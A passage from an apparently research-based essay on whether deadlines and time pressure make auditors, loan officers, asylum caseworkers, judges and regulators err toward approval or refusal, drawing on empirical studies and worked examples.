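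Investors' reactions also differed by company size. Doyle and Magilke (2013), in *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, found that the stock market reacted less to smaller companies' annual reports after the filing deadline was shortened to 75 days, as if the reports had become less informative. For larger companies, the reaction didn't change with the 75-day deadline but grew with the 60-day one. Earlier reports contain more recent news, and for large companies that benefit seems to have outweighed any loss of reliability.

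According to *The impact of accelerated filing requirements on meeting audit report deadlines*, which covers 2007 to 2013, large companies' audits finished with fewer days to spare than those of mid-sized companies, so loose deadlines don't explain why large companies escaped. They may have had better accounting systems, or auditors may have given them more staff.

Impink and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Krishnan and Yang that found no consistent evidence of worse reporting after the deadlines changed. But a later study by Bryant-Kutcher and colleagues found that mid-sized companies became more likely to have to correct their accounts, especially if their financial year ended in December. Auditors are busiest in the months after December because many companies' years end then. I think the first cut to the deadlines probably did some harm at smaller companies, but there is little sign of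 lasting harm at large ones.

In a conference paper, Hansen, Glover and Seidel compared audits by how close to the deadline they finished. Companies whose auditors signed near, on or slightly after the date had to correct their accounts more often than those whose auditors had over a week to spare. They also received more letters from the SEC questioning their reports. As with the drugs approved just before a deadline, the late audits may have been the difficult ones. Difficulty would explain the poor record of audits finished after the date at least as well as haste would.

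### Clients whose deadline had not moved

The smallest companies kept their 90-day deadline, but some were still worse off. Dong, Tate and Xu (2020) found in *Unexpected Consequences* that, after the rules changed, small companies whose auditors had many clients subject to the new rules waited longer for their audits and were more likely to change auditors than those whose auditors had few. Those that moved to an auditor with fewer such clients then got their audits sooner.

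Auditors had apparently moved staff away from the clients with more time left. The new report on internal controls also added to the auditors' work in that period, so the shorter deadline was only part of the cause. Dong and colleagues measured delay rather than errors, and a late audit may still be careful.

The spillover also makes deadline studies harder to interpret. A researcher might use the small companies as a comparison group, assuming the new rules didn't affect them. If their audits also got worse, the difference between the groups would understate the harm.

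### When time pressure helps an auditor

Having less time may even improve an auditor's judgement if she ignores information that was misleading her. Auditors are prone to the dilution effect, which *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) defines as underreacting to relevant information when irrelevant information comes with it. For example, an auditor who learns that a customer owing the company $1 million has gone bankrupt may rate the risk lower if she also reads where the customer's offices are and how many people work there.

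Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing of nondiagnostic information*, found that time pressure reduced the effect of irrelevant information on auditors' judgements, but making auditors answerable for their judgements did not. Margheim and colleagues describe a similar result from Choo (1995). Auditors judged better as pressure rose from low to moderate, because they used fewer irrelevant facts. At higher pressure they began to ignore relevant facts too, and their judgement got worse.

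So a deadline could help or harm, depending on how much time auditors had before it was set. McDaniel argued in 1990 that auditors already work at about the best level of pressure, so any increase makes them less effective. In her experiment, as Pietsch and Messier describe it, auditors with more time did better if they had a detailed programme to follow. As pressure rose, auditors worked more efficiently but less effectively, with or without the programme.

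In *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks, and How Does Task Ordering Affect Performance?*, Mocadlo (2016) describes McDaniel's finding that auditors with a detailed programme dropped some checks completely and finished the rest, while those without one were more likely to do part of every check. This matters for supervising hurried reviewers because a missing check is easier to spot than a half-finished one.

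In Mocadlo's own experiment, experienced auditors had a single time limit for two tasks. One was to verify that the company had recorded its sales correctly, which has a right answer. The other was to test an accounting estimate, which takes judgement and is harder for a supervisor to mark as wrong. Most auditors chose to do the sales task first. For them, a tighter limit made their work on the estimate worse but not their work on sales. Those who started with the estimate did worse on both tasks.

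Telling auditors that the estimate was high-risk didn't protect it. In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Coram and colleagues, auditors under time pressure skipped sample items only when the risk of error was low. But estimates were the part of the audit that the retired partners in Lambert and colleagues' study found hard to finish in time. Mocadlo cites a finding that 68.6 percent of the faults in US inspectors' reports on audits from 2007 and 2008 involved subjective tasks such as estimates.

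Telling auditors about the time limit earlier may work better than warning them about the risk. In an experiment by Low and Tan, also reviewed by Pietsch and Messier, auditors who learned of a tight limit while planning chose more effective tests and performed better. The SEC proposed its first cut to the filing deadline in 2002 and applied it from December 2003, which gave auditors time to plan, but earnings quality still fell at the companies whose audits got shorter.

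## Loan officers under monthly targets and heavy workloads

Researchers who study audits have to rely on indirect signs such as earnings quality, but a bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays. As with approved drugs, these records can't reveal false refusals. Nor does a default, or failure to repay, prove that an approval was false. In *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate the break-even point for a large Chinese bank, assuming that it earns 5.35 percent a year on a loan that is repaid and loses 60 percent of one that isn't. Lending is then profitable as long as the chance of default is below 5.35 / (5.35 + 60), or about 8 percent. If the bank lent only to people with a 5 percent chance of default, one loan in 20 would default even though every approval was sound.

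Many loan officers work to a monthly volume target. *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) reproduces a sample contract under which an officer is expected to make at least three loans or lend $600,000 a month. An officer who falls short may lose a bonus or her job. At the end of the month she is therefore short of time and has more to gain from each approval, and either could change her decisions.

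### Lending at the end of the month

In *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions*, Tzioumis and Gee (2013) used daily output records from a US commercial bank that set its mortgage officers a minimum monthly quota. Officers greatly increased their output toward the end of the month, partly by processing applications faster and partly by approving some marginal ones. Borrowers whose mortgages began on the last working day of the month were more likely to fall behind on their payments.

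The quicker processing, additional approvals and worse results closely match what critics of deadlines expect, but they may have causes other than time pressure. An officer who is one loan short of her quota has a reason to approve a doubtful applicant even if she has all afternoon to read the file. Difficult applications may also collect on the last day, as they may before a drug or audit deadline.

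Other lenders also have month-end surges. Cao, Fisman and colleagues (2018), in *Target setting and Allocative Inefficiency in Lending*, found that managers at two Chinese banks made more and larger loans in the final days of each month. Giacoletti and colleagues found a month-end surge in mortgage lending across the United States, using the confidential version of the mortgage application records that lenders file with the government. Applications arrive evenly through the month, but lenders issue about 80 percent more mortgages on the last day than on the first.

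Giacoletti and colleagues found that lenders issue about 28 percent more mortgages a day in the last week of the month than in the first. That would put only a little over a quarter of the month's loans in the last week, though the researchers write that about half of all mortgages begin then.

Borrowers cause some of the month-end surge. Someone who closes on the first of the month owes nearly a month's interest up front, and waiting until the end of the month cuts that bill by about $460 for the median borrower.

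### A smaller racial gap in approvals

Giacoletti and colleagues compared approval rates for Black and white mortgage applicants between 2018 and 2022, adjusting for credit scores, debts, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the recommendation of the lender's underwriting software. In the first week of the month, lenders approved Black applicants 2.4 percentage points less often than similar white applicants. By the last week, the difference was about zero. Approval rates rose for both groups over the month, by 2.4 points for white applicants and nearly five points for Black applicants.

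The records give the date a loan closed, not the date the lender approved it, so the approval rate can seem to rise when lenders' decisions haven't changed. Suppose an office approves 80 applications and refuses 20 every week. If ten of the borrowers approved in the third week wait until the fourth to close, the approval rate appears to be 78 percent in the third week and 82 percent in the fourth. Delayed closings probably account for some of the general rise in approvals.

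Postponed closings are a weaker explanation for the narrower racial gap. Black borrowers were no more likely than others to delay closing to save interest. The gap also shrank by about two points among people refinancing, who had no move to schedule. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' preferences account for less than half of the narrowing.

Officers' need to make more loans probably explains much of the rest. In a separate survey, Black borrowers were seven percentage points more likely than similar borrowers to report a delayed closing, and they more often had to correct credit errors or refile paperwork. An officer who is behind on loans has a reason to fix such an application, which an officer with plenty of loans might let fail. If an officer had issued fewer loans than most of her colleagues one month, her approval rate started the next month 1.2 points lower than it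 otherwise would have, but then rose by 0.9 points more. The racial gap in her approvals also narrowed by an extra half point. If this explanation is right, month-end pressure made officers work harder on some applications rather than review them superficially.

Repayment records from 1994 to 2018 support this account. Loans made in the last week of the month were no more likely to default within five years than those made in the first. Black borrowers defaulted about 0.5 percentage points more often than other borrowers with similar loans among first-week loans, but only 0.2 points more often among last-week loans. This gap should have grown if officers had been approving bad applications from Black borrowers. The pressure seems instead to have prevented some mistaken refusals.

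Most of those loans predate the 2018–2022 approval data, but the racial gap narrowed at month-end in the older records too. The result also doesn't directly contradict Tzioumis and Gee, who studied one bank and singled out the last working day, when an officer has the least time left and may need just one more loan. A national average over a whole week could hide harm on that day at a few lenders.

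### Paying for volume without a new deadline

A change in pay at one bank helps separate the effect of rewards from that of haste. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a pilot of the new pay scheme at one of the largest US commercial banks, covering over 30,000 small-business loan applications and more than 130 loan officers. In 2005 the bank moved about half of the officers from a fixed salary to 80 percent of that salary plus a bonus that depended mainly on how much they lent. The bank assigned officers to groups by which of two old computer systems handled their personnel records. In 2004, when all the officers had a fixed salary, the two groups received similar applications and made similar loans.

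The bank hoped the bonus would make officers look for new customers, but they approved more of the applications they received without bringing in more or better ones than before. The number of loans rose by 31 percent and their average size by 15 percent. In the bonus group, 17 percent of loans were larger than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5 percent outside it.

More of the loans also went bad. Within a year, 5.2 percent of the bonus group's borrowers were at least 90 days behind, compared with 4.2 percent for other officers. At that rate, 6.8 of every 131 loans in the bonus group went bad. If the 100 loans that officers would have made anyway went bad at the other officers' rate, they account for 4.2 of the bad loans. The 31 extra loans account for the other 2.6, a rate of 8.4 percent, which is twice the usual one. Their true rate is probably lower, because making the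 existing loans larger also raised defaults.

Loan officers on a bonus gave more weight to applicants' credit scores and almost none to their own risk ratings, which drew on customer interviews. They had apparently gathered warning signs and then ignored them. So a reviewer who gains from approving a case can do so perfunctorily even if she has time to examine it.

The pilot doesn't completely isolate the effect of pay, because a quarter of the score that set the bonus rewarded quick decisions. But the average decision time fell by only about three days, from about 40, which seems too small a change to explain 31 percent more loans. The month-end results at the bank Tzioumis and Gee studied could likewise be due more to the quota's rewards than to a shortage of time.

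Other pay schemes have made officers more careful. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, found in an experiment with bank loan officers that strong performance incentives led them to put more effort into screening applicants and to lend more profitably. Delaying the reward weakened the effect. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* describes a large international bank that rewarded volume but also penalised poor performance. Officers at risk of losing their bonuses looked for more customers and monitored their existing borrowers more closely, especially toward the end of the month.

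### More applications in a day

Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring time pressure by itself. They studied 145,982 applications for personal and small-business loans that 92 officers at the bank's headquarters decided in 2013 and 2014. An application form was 10 or 20 pages long, and the supporting documents could add hundreds more, but the median review took 18 minutes. Officers approved 34 percent of applications.

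Software assigned applications to the officers, so they didn't choose their workload. An officer might decide ten applications on a quiet day and 27 on a busy one, presumably under the same pay scheme. Busy officers worked longer hours but still spent less time than usual on each application.

Huang and colleagues sorted applicants by social status, meaning whether they worked for the state and whether they were local residents rather than migrants. Officers' review time was 53 percent shorter for low-status applicants and 38 percent shorter for high-status ones on the busiest tenth of days than on the least busy tenth. The approval rate for low-status applicants was also about eight percentage points lower on the busiest days, a drop equal to 45 percent of their average rate of 18 percent. The rate for high-status applicants, whom officers approved about half the time, was the same or slightly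 higher. The pattern was much the same when applicants were sorted by economic status, such as whether they owned a home.

Huang and colleagues measured review time as the gap between one decision and the next, so part of the fall in review time follows automatically from officers deciding more cases in a day. The informative result is that officers didn't shorten the gaps equally for all applicants.

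An officer might also have had a busy day because she felt like refusing people quickly. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues used only the part of her workload that came from the software's assignments. They also tested whether a rush of applications from one province changed her decisions on applicants from another province, where the number and quality of applicants had not changed. The results held in both tests.

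They explain the pattern with a model in which an officer knows the average default rate of an applicant's group and can spend time and energy learning about the individual. Reading an application is worth the effort only if it might change her mind. She therefore approves people from very safe groups unread, refuses people from very risky groups unread, and reads the applications in between. When she is busy, reading is harder to fit in, so she reads fewer applications from both ends of that middle range. Time pressure thus makes her decisions depend more on what she already believed about a group, whether from experience or prejudice.

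The model also shows how a bonus differs from a heavy workload. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, a loan earns 10 percent if the borrower repays and is a total loss if he doesn't. Individual default risks vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, and reading an application costs the equivalent of 2 percent of the loan. The first row of the table gives the resulting cut-offs. In the second row, reading costs 3 percent of the loan. In the third, it still costs 2 percent, but each approval earns a bonus worth 2 percent of the loan.

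| Situation | Approves unread if the group's average default rate is | Reads the application if it is | Refuses unread if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | below 5.8% | 5.8% to 12.4% | above 12.4% |
| Heavy workload | below 8.1% | 8.1% to 10.1% | above 10.1% |
| Bonus for each approval | below 7.6% | 7.6% to 14.2% | above 14.2% |

In a hypothetical case, a loan officer has two applicants, one from a group with an average default rate of 11 percent and the other from a group with an average of 7 percent. On an ordinary day, she reads both applications. Under a heavy workload, she refuses the first and approves the second without reading either. Her workload therefore has opposite effects on the two applicants, much as haste in the drift-diffusion model favours refusal instead of approval when good cases are rare.

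A bonus instead makes the officer read applications from a group with a 13 percent default rate, which she would otherwise refuse unread, so some good applicants in that group now get loans. This resembles the narrowing of the racial gap at the end of the month. But the bonus also makes her approve applications from the group with a 7 percent default rate without reading them, and accept riskier individuals when she does read. That resembles the American bonus pilot. A monthly target combines a bonus with a heavier workload, so in the model its effect could go in either direction.

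Huang and colleagues had no repayment data, so they can't show how many of the hurried refusals were mistaken. Some probably were, since many of the low-status applicants whom officers refused looked more creditworthy on paper than the typical high-status applicant they approved. The officers may still have been making the best use of their time, because Huang and colleagues don't assume in their model that officers are careless. The bank could have avoided some of these refusals by spreading applications more evenly among officers.

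### Faster business loans in Spain

*Screening and Loan Origination Time* (Peydró, Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) uses the Spanish central bank's register of business loans from 2002 to 2016, which records when a firm applied to a bank and when the bank granted the loan. Loans that banks granted three months faster were 4.5 percent more likely to default. The study's other figures imply that about 20 percent of these loans defaulted, so this is a rise of about 0.9 percentage points. The register doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the applications.

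Banks usually decide faster on safe firms, which would make quick loans look better. When Peydró and colleagues allowed for the firm, the bank and the terms of the loan, the link between faster decisions and more defaults didn't weaken. But banks also lent faster when financial markets were calm, especially where they faced more competition. A bank eager to expand may both hurry and accept more risk, so its willingness to take risks, rather than its haste, could cause the extra defaults.

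To separate haste from the bank's appetite for risk, Peydró and colleagues looked at loans that banks granted between 21 December and 7 January. Banks decided faster in those weeks, presumably because staff were trying to finish before their holidays, as drug regulators seem to do in December. The firms that got loans then didn't differ visibly from those that got them at other times. Using only the differences in speed that came from the holiday, the researchers again found that faster loans defaulted more. If bankers had put off difficult applications until January, the holiday loans should have defaulted less.

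The holiday test covers the last days of the year, when annual lending targets may fall due, so rewards and haste could again be acting together. Peydró and colleagues' controls may not remove this problem. The default figures also exclude refused applications. The Spanish evidence makes it fairly likely that haste produces worse loans, but it doesn't show whether haste makes banks approve a larger share of applications.

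### Refusals around midday

Tiredness can also reduce the attention a reviewer gives to each case, even when workload and pay stay the same. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, examined 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016 on borrowers' requests for easier repayment terms. On average, an officer decided 46 requests a day and approved 40 percent of them.

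For a typical request, the chance of approval was about 36 percent before 11 a.m. and 32 percent between noon and 2 p.m. It recovered by mid-afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. The bank's software set the order of requests, and the time of day didn't predict which customers would later repay, so officers probably weren't getting weaker requests at midday. Refusals were more common than approvals and slightly quicker, taking 11.2 minutes against 12.9. A tired officer could have leaned toward refusing for either reason.

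At least some of the midday refusals seem to have been mistakes. Baer and Schnall estimate that if officers had always decided as they did before 11 a.m., they would have approved 569 more requests that month and the bank would have recovered about $509,000 more. The recovery estimate depends on the assumption that easier terms caused customers to repay more often. Approved customers repaid more often than refused ones with similar records, but officers may have picked out the more reliable customers using information missing from the data.

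Lunch may have restored officers' willingness to approve loans, but Baer and Schnall couldn't test this directly because the bank had no record of when officers took breaks.

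## When time limits produce refusals, returned files or approval by silence

The third premise of the argument against deadlines, that less evidence leads to more approvals, probably doesn't hold where refusing has little downside for the reviewer, as may be the case for a tired or busy credit officer. A reviewer who runs short of time can also avoid deciding by closing the file on a technicality, asking for more information, or doing nothing, in which case the legal effect of her silence depends on the law.

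### Britain's drive to clear old asylum claims

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. In 2022 more than 100,000 claims were waiting, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that staff would clear the older ones by the end of 2023. According to the immigration law site EIN, these "legacy" claims were made before 28 June 2022, when much of a new asylum law took effect.

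The promise amounted to a volume target for the whole office. Staff decided about 690 claims a week in July 2022 and 1,310 in April 2023. They needed to average 2,200 a week from May to keep the promise, according to the National Audit Office's *The Asylum and Protection Transformation Programme*. The government declared the target met at the end of December, with 4,537 legacy claims still open.

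Home Office staff re-examine a sample of decisions and score each one. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent inspector of the border and immigration system, gives the scores for the main units that decide adults' claims. The last two periods in the table overlap by five months.

| Period | Decisions sampled | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but outcome judged correct | Unsatisfactory, and outcome judged wrong |
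|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The target is 75 percent satisfactory. In 2019 and 2020 the units met it in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. Asian Lite's *‘Only half of asylum decisions meet its quality standards’* (2024) reports that the Home Office's own figure, which is not limited to these units, fell from 72 percent in 2022-23 to 52 percent in the year of the drive.

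Haste may have damaged the reasoning more than the answers, but the evidence for this depends on a generous idea of a correct outcome. The checkers judged only 7 percent of outcomes wrong in 2023-24. However, *A quick one from me on the stats* points out that a decision can count as "probably correct" even if it contains what the Home Office calls a fail error, which by the department's definition means that the outcome cannot necessarily be relied on. Including those decisions raises the share that was wrong or unreliable to 26 percent.

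### Two hours for an interview

A caseworker's main source of evidence is an interview with the applicant, which the Home Office limited to two hours in 2023. More than half of interviews in the six months to November 2025 ran over two hours, and the Home Office says it has allowed up to three hours where necessary since late 2024. But about four in five caseworkers who gave Tuckett's inspectors an opinion said two hours was too short for a thorough interview.

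The inspectors read 102 case files and found that some caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short and had left important facts unexplored. An internal Home Office review had found the same in autumn 2024, and staff gave time pressure as the reason. The share of interviews that needed a second session was 2.1 percent when there was no time limit and 17.7 percent between October 2024 and June 2025.

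This is fairly direct evidence for the second premise, that reviewers with less time examine less, but inexperience probably also caused some of the mistakes. The Home Office hired more than 800 caseworkers in the first nine months of 2023 without testing them for the skills the job needs. Many soon left, and the annual departure rate reached 42 percent.

### More grants, more refusals and many more withdrawals

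The drive produced both grants and refusals. Staff borrowed from other departments handled straightforward claims through a streamlined process that gave asylum to over 13,000 adults, according to an earlier report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, *An inspection of asylum casework* (2023). Refusals then tripled from one quarter to the next, reaching more than 15,000 in the last quarter of 2023, according to IPPR's *Quick decisions on asylum ‘could come back to haunt’ the Home Office* (2024).

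That surge may reflect hurried staff leaning toward refusal, but it could also result from the order in which they decided claims. If they granted the easy claims first, the doubtful ones would pile up at the end of the year, as they can before any deadline.

The grant rate fell too. Home Office staff granted about three-quarters of the claims they decided in 2022. The Refugee Council's *Rescue, Recovery and Reform* (2024) used grant rates from the year before the July 2024 election to estimate that just over half of the people then waiting would get asylum. But claims made after June 2022 face a stricter standard of proof, and the mix of nationalities had changed, so haste may have had little to do with the fall.

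The effort of writing a decision can't explain the refusals either. In Tuckett's survey, 38 percent of caseworkers said their training had equipped them to write a grant effectively, but only 26 percent said so of a refusal. Caseworkers who wanted the easier decision to write would therefore have granted more claims.

Treating a claim as withdrawn was an even easier way to finish it. The Home Office can do this if an applicant misses an interview or returns a questionnaire late. The Press and Journal reports 24,027 withdrawn applications in 2023, up from 5,255 in 2022, and the Home Office had withdrawn 79 percent of them. Withdrawals counted as outcomes and made up 22 percent of all decisions between June 2022 and the 2023 inspection. Only one of these withdrawals went through a formal quality check.

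Some of these applicants had surely given up or left the country. But a caseworker who closes a claim for a missed appointment never finds out whether the person was a refugee, so the office had found a way to meet its target without reviewing the cases. These closures are the clearest effect of the drive, and they would not be included in a count of grants and refusals.

### What appeals and later checks found

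New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022-23 to over 29,000 in 2023-24. More refusals lead to more appeals even if every refusal is right, so the rise doesn't prove that decisions got worse. A Home Office unit reviews a few refusals before they reach a tribunal. Of those it withdrew in 2024, 74 percent were wrong or partly flawed. Because this figure covers only refusals the unit chose to withdraw, the error rate for all refusals could be far lower.

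Nobody appeals against a grant, so mistaken approvals have to be found another way. In August and September 2025 a team of senior Home Office caseworkers examined 47 grants. In 37 of them the caseworker had approved the claim perfunctorily, without enough evidence to make a decision. The team thought these grants were probably incorrect, but the finding doesn't show that, because someone whose file contains little evidence may still be a refugee.

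The drive also moved part of the wait to the appeals stage. The National Audit Office followed 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023. The Independent reports that in September 2025, 56 percent of them still had no final outcome and a quarter of all 5,000 were waiting for an appeal decision. Caseworkers could have learned from the results of appeals, but the Home Office's computer system couldn't send those results to their units.

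### Federal judges and the six-month list

American judges offer a better test of whether haste favours one answer. Every 31 March and 30 September, the federal courts publish a list of the motions that each judge has left undecided for more than six months. A late motion stays open, and the judges have lifetime jobs and fixed salaries, so the only penalty is embarrassment. One judge called the list a "report of shame", according to Jotwell.

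In *Nudges for Judges*, Petkun (2021) explains why the list works almost like an experiment. A motion's age is counted from 30 days after filing, and the motion is listed only if it is more than six months old on 31 March or 30 September. If a lawyer files on 25 February, the judge has until 30 September, about seven months. A motion filed on 4 March is slightly too young for the September list, so the judge has until the following 31 March, almost 13 months. Lawyers don't seem to time their motions around the list, so comparing motions from either side of the cut-off comes close to giving some judges six extra months at random.

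Researchers have mostly studied motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide a case without a trial. Defendants file about two-thirds of them. *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) found that judges closed many more cases in the week before each list. The list reduced the average time to resolve a motion by 10 to 30 days. An earlier draft, which Jotwell describes, reported that rulings near the deadline were 18 percent more likely to favour defendants. Appeal courts were also 40 percent more likely to send back cases that judges had closed in the week before a list.

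Later research didn't support the finding about defendants, which came from fewer than 800 motions. Petkun collected 475,840 motions and got the same result with a simple comparison, but it disappeared when he compared motions filed just before and just after the cut-off. *The Two Days of the Year*, from the site Law Street Media, also found little difference in 2022, when judges granted 52 percent of motions in September and 53 percent in the five months before.

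The finding about errors has held up better. Petkun called the evidence on quality mixed in a 2021 draft. The later draft, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), reports that six extra months left the shares of motions granted and denied about the same but made an appeal court roughly four percentage points more likely to uphold the ruling. False cut-off dates one or two months from the real one produced no such difference. Petkun (2026) concludes in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* that the most exposed matters finish about 14 percent faster and that appeal courts reverse them more often.

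So the list seems to make rulings worse without favoring either side. Only about a quarter of the rulings were appealed, and a judge with more time may write a more persuasive opinion for the same result, so the effect on accuracy could be smaller than it appears. Still, these rulings roughly fit the case in which haste adds errors of both kinds without changing the approval rate.

The drift-diffusion model would predict only a small lean here, because judges grant about 61 percent of these motions at least in part. The work involved also gives judges reasons to rule either way. A denial is safer in the short run because the losing side usually can't appeal it right away, but it leaves the judge with a case that may go to trial, while a grant can end the case.

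The list saves less time than the bunching suggests. Petkun estimates a total saving of about 4 percent, and later delays offset part of the initial gain. In de Figueiredo and colleagues' sample, about a fifth of the motions that missed one list then waited until the last three weeks before the next. Clerks plan around the dates too. A Colorado magistrate judge said at a legal discussion that a motion filed in May wouldn't reach the list until the following March, and imagined a clerk's reaction: "I've got seven months before the judge will be mad at me" (Colorado Politics, 2023).

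### Judges with a quota, and judges with too many appeals

Croatian judges face a harsher penalty, since they can lose their jobs if they repeatedly earn less than 80 percent of the points required each year for deciding cases. Court presidents check their progress every month. In *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, Chen and Nagarathinam studied 4.1 million suits that these judges decided between 2010 and 2016. Courts closed about twice as many cases on the last day of the month as on an average day.

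The losing side appealed late-month decisions about 9 percent more often, a rise of 0.4 percentage points from a base of 4.3 percent. Judges also issued these decisions sooner after the last hearing, so they don't seem to have saved their hardest cases for the deadline. But an appeal is a weaker sign of error than a reversal, and the study doesn't include the outcomes of the appeals.

Chen and Nagarathinam also found that companies sued in these courts earned about a third less profit after a late-month ruling than after an earlier one, a very large effect for a few days' difference in timing. But the drop doesn't show how much harm mistaken rulings did. If judges ruled against defendants more often at month-end, profits would fall even if the rulings were right.

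Time pressure may push appeal judges more clearly toward upholding decisions, because that is their usual answer and takes less explaining. Petkun cites a 2011 article by Bert Huang, which found that federal appeal courts reversed fewer rulings when a wave of immigration cases added to their work. A later article found that the effect varied from court to court. Ash and MacLeod (2015), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, found that when state supreme court judges came under less time pressure, they wrote better-researched opinions that other judges cited more often.

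### Stopping the clock

Many offices let reviewers who can't finish in time stop or restart the clock. The FDA does this by returning an application, and patent examiners do it with "shotgun" rejections.

Under American merger law, companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may go ahead if the government does nothing. The wait can be extended in three ways. Officials who need longer can send a detailed demand for documents, known as a second request, which extends the wait until some time after both companies have complied. The buyer can instead withdraw its notice and promptly refile it, which gives officials another 30 days. The companies and the government can also agree on a longer timetable. A company may volunteer for delay because the likely alternative is a second request, which costs far more.

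The effect of a pause on errors depends on what happens when the deadline passes. If silence means approval, as it does for mergers, a pause can prevent a mistaken approval. If the case would have stayed open anyway, a pause mainly makes the office's record look better. An office that reports only the share of cases it finishes on time can improve that figure by returning more files.

Managers sometimes respond by limiting these pauses, which brings the original pressure back. Tuckett's inspectors heard that no more than 15 percent of first asylum interviews were supposed to lead to a second, though the Home Office denies having a target. Some units banned second interviews when the first had merely run out of time. Others encouraged caseworkers to send applicants the remaining questions in writing, which makes it harder to probe unclear answers.

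### Seven working days to stop a bank

British law on money laundering makes approval the default. A bank commits a crime if it moves money it suspects is criminal without first asking the National Crime Agency for permission. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may proceed. A refusal blocks the transaction for another 31 days while investigators seek a court order, and a court can extend that period. If the period ends without an order, the bank may proceed.

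In the year to March 2022 the agency refused just over 2,000 of about 83,000 requests, and it later granted many of the refused requests, according to Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22* (2023). Banks have a strong reason to ask whenever they have any doubt, and the agency may see no prospect of proving a crime, so an approval rate of nearly 98 percent isn't necessarily a sign of perfunctory review.

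Most approvals don't seem to come from silence either. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an average decision time of 2.8 days in 2024-25. If that average includes the requests that ran the full seven days, they could make up 40 percent of the total only if staff answered all the others instantly, so the true share must be well below that.

Staff have had fewer requests to handle. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* puts the peak at about 105,000 in the year to March 2021. By 2024-25 the number had fallen to 57,666. One likely reason is a 2023 change that lets banks handle many transactions under £1,000 without asking. The time limit stayed the same, but the agency could spend more time on larger sums.

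Results improved over part of that period. Refusals in cases with no earlier police investigation rose by 61 percent in 2023-24, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. The next year, investigators used 2,048 freezing, forfeiture and restraint orders after such requests to deny suspects a record £382.6 million, up 59 percent, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance*. More staff and greater use of court extensions may have helped as much as the smaller caseload.

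All of these figures cover money that investigators stopped, so they don't count false approvals. Nobody knows how much of the money that went through was criminal.

### Share offerings during the 2025 shutdown

The United States has a similar rule for companies that sell securities to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company's registration statement, which describes the business and its risks, takes effect 20 days after filing unless the SEC intervenes. Companies normally give up this right by adding a sentence that postpones the effective date until the SEC's staff have finished their comments.

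When the federal government shut down in October 2025, most of the SEC's staff were on furlough and couldn't review new filings. A company could leave out the postponing sentence, wait 20 days and sell its shares, and some did. Nobody reviewed these filings, so they didn't go through because a reviewer leaned toward approval. Investors could still sue over misleading statements, which gave the companies, their lawyers and their banks a reason to check the documents themselves. The bank rule and the shutdown show that approval by silence can be a backstop when an agency has enough staff, but replaces review when it has no staff available.

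### Predicting the direction of error

When a deadline expires, the default outcome decides any case that reviewers haven't reached. In the cases they do reach, the direction in which they err probably depends on which answer takes less effort and which mistake people are more likely to notice. If the easier answer also risks the more noticeable mistake, the direction is hard to predict.

The table applies this reasoning to the offices described so far. The reasoning is partly based on the patent results, so its agreement with them does not independently confirm it. The asylum row fits only partly, because refusals rose along with withdrawals.

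| Decision | Default on expiry | Answer that takes less work | Error more likely to be noticed | Predicted result of haste | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, final decision | Stays open | Grant | False refusal, because the applicant objects | False approvals | More grants, and worse ones |
| Patent, first review | Stays open | Provisional rejection | Neither, because the examiner can correct it later | Temporary false refusals | Fewer approvals on the last day |
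| New drug in the US | Stays off the market | Sending the file back | False approval | Returned files and refusals | Unknown, because data on refusals are missing |
| Asylum claim in the UK | Stays open | Withdrawal, then grant | False refusal, through appeals | Closed files, then false approvals | Withdrawals more than quadrupled, but refusals surged too |
| Summary judgment in US courts | Stays open | Denial at first, grant in the long run | Wrong grant, through appeals | Errors both ways, perhaps leaning toward denial | Grant rate about the same, more reversals |
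| Suspect bank transaction in the UK | Goes ahead | Silence | False refusal, because the customer complains | False approvals | Very few refusals, error rate unknown |
| US share offering during the shutdown | Takes effect | Silence | False approval, but only after investors lose money | Approval without review | Some offerings went ahead, error rate unknown |

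## The case for deadlines: what delay costs and what a limit can improve

The studies of haste described so far mostly measure mistakes. They leave out what people lose while they wait for a decision.

### Delay as a temporary refusal

An office that takes two years to approve a sound application has in effect refused it for two years. A US appeals court said in 1980 that delay can deprive companies, their competitors or the public of "rights and economic opportunities" (quoted in Wu, 2025).

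Delay and false refusal can both be measured in years of lost benefit. In the invented office with 1,000 applications, reviewers correctly approved 500. Deciding those cases 240 days sooner would give the applicants a combined 120,000 more days, or about 329 years, of whatever they had applied for. If each approval provides ten years of benefit, that gain equals preventing about 33 false refusals. A deadline that saved this much time could therefore cause up to about 33 extra false refusals without leaving applicants worse off overall. The limit would be far lower if the extra errors were false approvals of something dangerous.

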